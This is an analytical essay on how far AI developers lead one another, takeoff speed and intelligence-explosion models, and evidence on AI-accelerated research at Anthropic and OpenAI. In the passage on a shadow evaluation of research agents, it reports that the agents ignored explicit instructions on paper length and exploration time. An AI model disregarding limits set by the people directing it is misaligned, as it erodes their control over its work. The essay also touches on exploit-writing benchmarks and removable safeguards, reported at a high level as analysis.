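Epoch AI's two figures for the gap don't agree under this conversion either. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress, but Epoch AI estimates four months. The main reason is probably that its matching rule treats a model as level when the difference could be noise, while the gap in points includes the whole difference. If horizons double with every five points, a gap of 8 points means horizons differ by a factor of 3, while a gap of four months means a factor of 2.

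A lag measured in months can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same, if the frontier advances faster. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, so an 8-point gap took 16 months to cross. At the current rate, it takes seven months. thezvi makes this point about Kimi K3, whose lag was shorter than those of earlier Chinese models but represented more progress per month.

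CAISI's scores convert directly to odds. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds are about 14 times as high, with a range of 11 to 18 times within the margins of error.

More than half of that distance is between GPT-5.5 and another American model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out only 11 weeks earlier. Opus 4.6 scored 999, so GPT-5.5's odds were 4.5 times as high. The odds for Opus 4.6 were about three times DeepSeek's. Since DeepSeek's model was about level with GPT-5, we can also read the 460 points as OpenAI's progress between August 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, a developer would have to be almost two years behind for the gap to reach 1,200 points, or a thousandfold difference in odds.

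### How long leads last

GPT-4 has had the longest lead on the ECI, staying at the top for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

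At the current rate, the top score rises about 2 ECI points in seven weeks, so a typical leader loses first place to a model that is only slightly better. A company can lead for longer than any of its models, because its own next model may take over. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, for example, held the record one after the other. Countries' leads last longer still. Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States.

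The lead also still changes often. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

The most discussed recent lead began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a general release and gave access to selected organisations so they could find flaws in their own software.

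Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its points are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. It fitted one line to its best models up to a chosen break and another to those from the break onwards, then divided the second slope by the first to get a *slope ratio*. With the break at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3.

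The two ratios differ so much because the period after the break is very short. If a company that normally gains 15 points a year releases a model 6 points above its trend two months after the break, it has gained 8.5 points in those two months. That is a rate of 51 points a year, for a slope ratio of 3.4. If a model equally far above the trend comes out four months after the break, the ratio is 2.2, and if it comes out after a year, the ratio is 1.4. The ratio depends on the timing of releases as well as the size of the jump.

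Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line, within the normal error.

This return to trend suggests that Mythos Preview had not yet sped up the development of Anthropic's other models. The evidence is weak because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 appeared. Mythos Preview is also rumoured to be far larger than the Opus models. If so, the jump may have come from a single increase in size rather than from faster progress at a given size.

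Anthropic's lead over other companies was smaller than the jump from its own earlier models. scaling01 converts Anthropic's figure to about 161 points on the public ECI, with an interval from 158 to 166, and cites two other conversions that agree. The best public rival at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.7, about three months behind. Sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and brought the difference well within the uncertainty.

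In cybersecurity the lead was clearer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and placed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend (interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks.

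Most of Mythos Preview's advantage was in writing exploits, which are programs that use a known flaw to attack software. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. GPT-5.5 scored higher on CAISI's set of hacking challenges, 71% to 66%.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic's programme provided up to $100 million in credits, so the organisations may have found more only because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked.

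### Unreleased models

Public comparisons date a model from its release, but its developer may have had it for months. If both companies delay their releases equally, the lag comes out right. Otherwise,

measured lag = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay.

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. A model of similar general capability, Fable 5, reached the public on 9 June, three and a half months later. If a follower had finished an equally good model on 9 June and released it the same day, it would have seemed level with Anthropic while being three and a half months behind. (The February version may have been weaker than the final one, which would make the true delay shorter.)

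Companies still restrict some releases. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing and is available only to approved security customers. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may be too low because it includes only models with enough public benchmark results. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in July, and that this made Kimi K3 look closer than it was.

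Forward-looking estimates of the lag are about twice the backward-looking estimate for Kimi K3, though they depend on a converted score and on trends that may change. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's score around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement (with an interval of about 9 to 14 months). The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, give a lag of a little under nine months.

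An eleven-month gap corresponds to a ratio of nearly 7 in time horizons. At the current pace, a company would have to keep its models secret for nearly three years beyond its visible lead to bring the ratio to a thousand.

### Tasks that only one model can do

An average can also hide a difference between doing something occasionally and never doing it. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack from UK AISI, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its cyber index because UK AISI had not published the average number of steps that Mythos Preview completed.

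When one system scores zero, a test can give only a lower limit on the ratio between two systems' odds of success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on ExploitBench, the strongest American models took full control of the target program on 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none. At 95% confidence, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as 7%. The American models' odds were therefore at least about 12 times as high, but the test cannot distinguish a ratio of 12 from one of 12,000. With only ten attempts, as on Cooling Tower, a model that never succeeds could have a true success rate of up to 26%.

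The same assessment shows how much the ratio depends on what we count. In another simulated attack, on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and the strongest American models completed 28.5, or 1.7 times as many. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best models finished it in 6 and 7, so their odds of finishing were 14 and 21 times as high. The second comparison would matter to an attacker who needs every step to work, but it is very imprecise because each model made only ten attempts.

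The gap an attacker faces also depends on access. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. The public versions refuse many requests to carry out attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. For attackers without special access, the gap between the tools they can use is therefore smaller than the gap in capability.

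## How quickly could one developer pull away from the rest?

The leading developers are a few months ahead of their followers, and at the current pace of progress this makes their models' time horizons two to four times as long. If progress sped up, a lead of the same few months would mean a much larger gap. Philosophers and economists were debating that possibility long before anyone ranked chatbots.

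### The takeoff debate

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that did all intellectual work better than people could therefore design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012) argued that human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI in this way. The argument did not assume that chips would keep improving at their historical rate.

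The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whether one project ends up in front depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If a takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it together. A takeoff of months or years could go either way, because technological races often have lags of that length. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

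If time horizons double every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader's horizon twice as long as the follower's. If progress were four times as fast, the same four-month lead would contain four doublings, and the leader's horizon would be 16 times as long. If progress were ten times as fast, the lead would contain ten doublings, and the leader's horizon would be about a thousand times as long.

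Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of that effort, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as effort grows.

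Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated this question with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky expected one project to leap ahead. Human brains have three to four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and follow much the same plan, but only humans have reached the Moon. He concluded that a modest change in design can have enormous effects, so the project that found the right one might go from obscurity to dominance before anyone could respond. He also cited Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. This was enough for the reaction to double every two minutes, but with slightly less than one it would have died out.

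Hanson replied that ability comes from many separate pieces of knowledge, which no single insight can replace. Innovators also sell or leak their discoveries, so the rest of the economy advances with them. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, about every 1,000 years afterwards, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. No single farm or factory took over the world during either acceleration.

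The two men also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and overtook its predecessors in 2017. Yudkowsky saw it as support for his view because a fairly simple method had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go. Hanson thought a board game was poor evidence about work that requires many kinds of knowledge.

Language models partly support both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. A single training process produces skill in law, chemistry and programming at once, which looks more like Yudkowsky's general design than Hanson's collection of separate tools. But the models learn from a vast body of human writing, and several companies build nearly equal ones within months of each other, as Hanson would expect. Training them also costs far too much for a small, obscure project, so if one developer does pull away, it will probably be a company already near the front.

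### The returns parameter

The current version of the argument is about AI research. A developer's models write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This work produces better training methods, which allow the same chips to produce a more capable model or run more copies of it. The developer then has more and better AI researchers for the next round, without hiring anyone or buying more chips.

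Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this loop with a theory that economists use to explain growth. In a simplified form,

growth rate of efficiency = *c* × (research effort)^*λ* / (efficiency)^*β*.

Efficiency here means the amount of effective compute a developer gets from each real operation, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below one if researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The *returns parameter* is the ratio of the two:

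*r* = *λ* / *β*.

If research effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually doubles *r* times for every doubling of effort.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, whereas greater efficiency adds no researchers when people do the work. Each doubling of efficiency then comes sooner than the last if *r* is above one, because the extra researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty, but takes longer than the last if *r* is below one.

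Suppose the first doubling takes four months and *λ* is one.

| Returns parameter *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 64 months | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.5 months | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 1 month | 13 months |

The time needed for a thousandfold gain in efficiency falls from about eight years to two as *r*, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research effort, rises from 0.8 to 1.2. The historical data don't determine *r* nearly this precisely. Epoch AI guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. If research effort has doubled every year, *r* is 3.3, with a range from 1 to 5.6. If effort has quadrupled every year, *r* is 1.7, with a range from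 0.5 to 2.8. The second range includes values at which the feedback loop fades and values at which it speeds up sharply.

*r* cannot stay high for ever, because there must be a best possible way to train a model on a given set of chips. Davidson and Houlden therefore include the distance between current software and that limit as a separate parameter. They also include the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research. A loop that starts fast may hit the limit within months, but people may never pay much attention to one that starts slowly.

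Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, add two slower loops. In one, AI improves chip technology, and in the other, it improves the whole process of producing AI, including chip manufacturing. They estimate that each loop could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. The estimate covers only this ceiling, not how soon anyone could approach it.

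The loops also differ in who benefits. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because a developer could cause one using chips it already has. An explosion that includes manufacturing would involve many industries and countries, so the gains would probably spread more widely.

### Waiting for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Suppose a project takes ten days, with seven days of thinking and programming and three days of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 days, which is only 2.7 times as fast overall. Even if the thinking and programming were instant, the project would be only 3.3 times as fast.

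The same bottleneck can stop the loop from accelerating. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and computing power for experiments:

research effort = √(AI labour × experiment compute).

If the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41%. This halves the returns parameter *r*, so a loop with an *r* of 2 behaves as though *r* were 1, and progress continues at a steady pace instead of accelerating.

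One reply is that greater efficiency also lets researchers run more experiments. If an equally informative experiment needs half the operations, the same chips can run twice as many. In the formula above, labour and experiments would then both double, and *r* would return to 2. Better researchers may also choose their experiments more carefully or stop hopeless ones early.

The strength of this reply depends on how well small experiments predict results at full size. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size, so researchers who tested both only at a very small scale would have underestimated it. If important methods have to be tested at close to full size, reducing the compute needed for small experiments won't remove the bottleneck.

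Full training runs also take a long time. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that a company trying to fit several generations of models into a year would have to shorten its runs, which would favour smaller and faster models. The company would give up some of the possible gain in quality to complete more rounds of the loop.

### When one developer is *k* times as fast

We can calculate how fast a gap opens without knowing what causes the leader's extra speed. Suppose followers' time horizons grow eightfold a year, which means they double every four months. If the leader progresses *k* times as fast, its horizon grows by a factor of 8^*k* a year. The gap between them therefore opens at

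0.9 × (*k* − 1) orders of magnitude a year,

where 0.9 is the base-10 logarithm of 8.

| Leader's relative speed, *k* | Ratio of horizons after one year | Time to a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.9 | 11 years |
| 2 | 8 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 64 | 20 months |
| 5 | about 4,100 | 10 months |
| 10 | about 130 million | 4.4 months |

These figures assume that the two developers start level and that followers learn nothing from the leader. A head start makes little difference. For example, a four-month lead gives the leader one of the ten doublings it needs, which at *k* = 2 shortens the wait from 3.3 years to 3.

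The table also assumes that the difference in speed lasts, but followers may speed up when they reach the capability that made the leader faster. Suppose any developer that reaches a certain level of capability starts to progress five times as fast. If the follower gets there four months after the leader, the leader will have made 20 months of ordinary progress in the meantime, and its horizon will be 32 times as long. From then on both progress at the same speed, so the ratio stays at 32. A thousandfold gap would require a tenfold speed-up or an initial lead of eight months.

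If rivals speed up at the same time as the leader, *k* stays at one and the ratio doesn't change. Changes in the ratio therefore depend on the leader's speed compared with its rivals' speed, which may be very different from its speed compared with its own past.

### What forecasters expect

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means what developers have recently achieved in a year through better software and more computing power combined. In the explosion, software alone would produce that progress, and any growth in computing power would add to it.

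If the rest of the industry kept to its old pace, the leader would have to make about 4.3 years of progress in one year to open a thousandfold gap in time horizons. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 20% to 60% chance of this, assuming that the leader has fully automated its AI research and its rivals have not. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

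Greenblatt's median guess is similar, at about five years of progress in the first year after full automation, equivalent to his six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He defines full automation strictly, as the point at which removing all but five or ten of the people working on AI research would slow progress by less than 5%. He assumes that the first AI researchers would work at 50 times human speed. To get this figure, he multiplies guesses of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching between larger and smaller models, then rounds down from 60.

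He also expects early automation to bring a faster takeoff. If AI systems advance from the level of a typical researcher to that of the best within a year, progress is already rapid, so there is less reason to expect the next year to be slow.

The AI Futures Project gave much larger speed-ups in the takeoff forecast it published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It used a *progress multiplier*, which compares a company's progress in methods with the progress it would make without AI help. The table below assumes that methods and growth in computing power normally each account for half of all progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its usual pace. A multiplier of 5 then makes overall progress three times as fast.

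| Stage in the forecast | Progress multiplier | Overall speed | Time to a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3 times | 20 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 13 times | 3.3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | about 125 times | 10 days |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | about 1,000 times | about a day |

The last column applies only to a rival that gets no help from AI. If the rival has reached the superhuman coder stage when the leader reaches the next one, the rival moves at 3 times the ordinary pace and the leader at 13 times. The gap then grows by 30 doublings a year, reaching a thousandfold in about four months. Gaps that open within days depend on the final two stages, which have the least evidence.

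Over the past year, forecasters including Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have become more confident in a fast takeoff. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. By November, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd was extrapolating Anthropic's internal data to near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck.

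Sceptics point to the difference between these forecasts and the work that AI agents complete. Naam found the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* far too long for real research tasks. Yet Zvi says progress at Anthropic is accelerating several months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be right, because AI assistants may greatly speed up a company's progress before they can replace anyone. Naam measures which tasks an agent can finish alone, while Zvi is looking at how fast a company's models improve when its researchers have assistants.

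### What happened at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. In an August 2026 report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up was above 2 times. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

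METR then investigated Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

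METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year, they now gain about 29.

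This slope ratio is less sensitive to one well-timed release than the ratios Anthropic calculated after Mythos Preview, because it covers a full year after the break. But Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

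Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reasons for caution. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look fast by comparison. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

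METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress has doubled, that would make it about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because Anthropic could have kept its training compute on trend while spending more on staff, experiments and the AI systems its researchers use.

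Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

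### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the benchmarks show. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 gave a figure about half as large. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because they come from informal polls that employees answered with little effort.

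Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less than the twelvefold gain individuals would get on their AI-assisted tasks. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time, so the company works about twice as fast.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. It found that the company's summary had counted one missing response as negative, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it.

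Counts of code avoid the problem of self-assessment, but a line of code may not be worth as much as it used to be. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that, if a line is still worth as much, coding agents alone must have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and Kwa says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

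The assumption about the value of code is crucial. In one standard economic model,

research output = code^*s* × other work^(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the importance of code. If *s* is one-third, eight times the code doubles research output. If agents write such wordy programs that the code is really worth only four times as much, output rises by a factor of 1.6.

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings. Research speed does not rise in proportion to this share. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and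 at 99% a hundred times. Most of the final speed-up would therefore depend on automating the hardest tasks.

Those tasks seem to include deciding what is worth investigating. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a "shadow evaluation" designed by a group from Princeton University and UK AISI. Agents worked on questions from completed but unpublished research, and the original researchers judged the agents' two papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers firmly rejected both papers. The agents had misjudged what makes a result publishable, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research design, and failed to get out of dead ends. They also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on paper length and exploration time. A second model with different software failed in the same ways.

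Two papers are a small sample, and later models may do better, but the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. OpenAI describes its progress similarly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company says it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Without help, OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks of four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

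### Has anyone pulled away?

If Anthropic had progressed at twice its rivals' speed since October 2025, it would have gained a year on them by October 2026, or about 14 ECI points at the industry's usual rate. Public rankings don't show a gain of that size. In May 2026, seven months into that period, Anthropic's best public model was about three points behind OpenAI's, and in November it had only just overtaken Google on the Artificial Analysis index.

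Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic started from behind. Naam attributes much of the company's public acceleration to catching up with the frontier. Its rivals have probably sped up too, since they also use AI in their research. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would then be closer to the speed of the whole industry. If Anthropic and the industry had started at the same pace, and were now 1.9 and 1.4 times as fast as before, *k* would be about 1.4. If the other developers' horizons doubled every four months, a thousandfold gap would then take more than nine years to develop.

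A developer's lead could be larger than its public models show. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, and METR included them in its assessment. According to Zvi, including them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Unreleased models matter to the loop because a company's own researchers can use them before anyone else. But OpenAI and Google also have unreleased models, and METR has not published a comparable assessment of either company.

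The leader may also choose to move more slowly than it could. During METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules a few days earlier. If only the leader slowed down, *k* would fall below one and the gap would shrink.

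Anthropic's redactions suggest that the company doesn't regard its advantage as secure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the decision to withhold the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he considers the details commercially sensitive and fears that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, at least some of Anthropic's extra speed comes from methods that its rivals could copy once they knew about them.

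## What lets followers catch up?

Secrecy can delay rivals but seldom stops them for long. They can hire a leader's staff, train on its models' answers, or learn from a product launch that a result is possible. Better chips and methods also make old results cheaper to reproduce. But these close a gap only if they help followers more than they help the leader, and several help the leader at least as much.

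### Cheaper training helps both sides

Training a program to classify the photographs in the ImageNet benchmark with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two consequences of such declines. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets better performance for the same money.

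Suppose a capability costs $10 billion to reach today, and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company that spends $1 billion on training will reach it in one year, a company that spends $10 million in three years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 in six. By then all three have the capability, but the first company still has 100,000 times the hobbyist's effective compute.

This example assumes that budgets stay fixed and that everyone has the same methods. But the cost of training the leading language models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a follower whose budget grows more slowly falls further behind.

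A limit on useful performance helps followers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the biggest spender has little room to improve, and smaller ones can reach nearly the same accuracy. But in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, Pilz and colleagues expect even a small lead to bring most of the rewards.

### Copying methods

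Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether each route to catching up helps companies with little computing power more than companies with a lot. This matters because a new method that helps both equally leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

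Followers used to catch up most easily by reading published research. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers of open-weight models still publish a good deal, and the leaders read it, so publication may now help the leaders more than their followers.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Nobody seems to have measured how much efficiency a company gains this way, and researchers move from followers to leaders as well as from leaders to followers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the richer companies probably have the advantage in hiring.

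After one company makes a breakthrough, others know the effort is worthwhile, which helps them catch up. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's model, R1, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a tenth of a speculative estimate for o1.

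*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. For the models that began the current period of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that the time halves with each period, but it covers only three periods, and the fall from 8.5 months to the 6 months for GPT-5.2 is less than a third. Closed models had also improved by the time open models matched these early versions.

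Copying has limits. Even a follower that knows exactly what to do might need three months for a new training run, during which the leader continues to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to find out what works.

### Learning from the leader's model

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers more directly. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

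According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

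Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China, so it is not a neutral source. Fortune (2026) also notes that the line between such campaigns and standard industry practice is unclear.

MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek probably benefited to very different degrees. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens of text, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length per exchange, Moonshot would have obtained 26 billion and DeepSeek 1.2 billion. For comparison, developers can distil R1 into a smaller model with around 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's reported exchanges therefore seem too few to explain much of its progress, unless it chose them very carefully.

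Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The table shows R1's scores and those of four smaller models trained on its answers. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Size is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
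| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation also saves several orders of magnitude of training compute on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA. For a broad range of skills, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. A follower probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning in many settings.

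### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

Together, these routes reduce the computing power a developer needs to match an old capability. One analyst estimated the rate by combining Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score level, in steps of five points, the analyst found the models that reached it with record-low compute and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level. An average weighted by the analyst's confidence in each level was about 60-fold a year.

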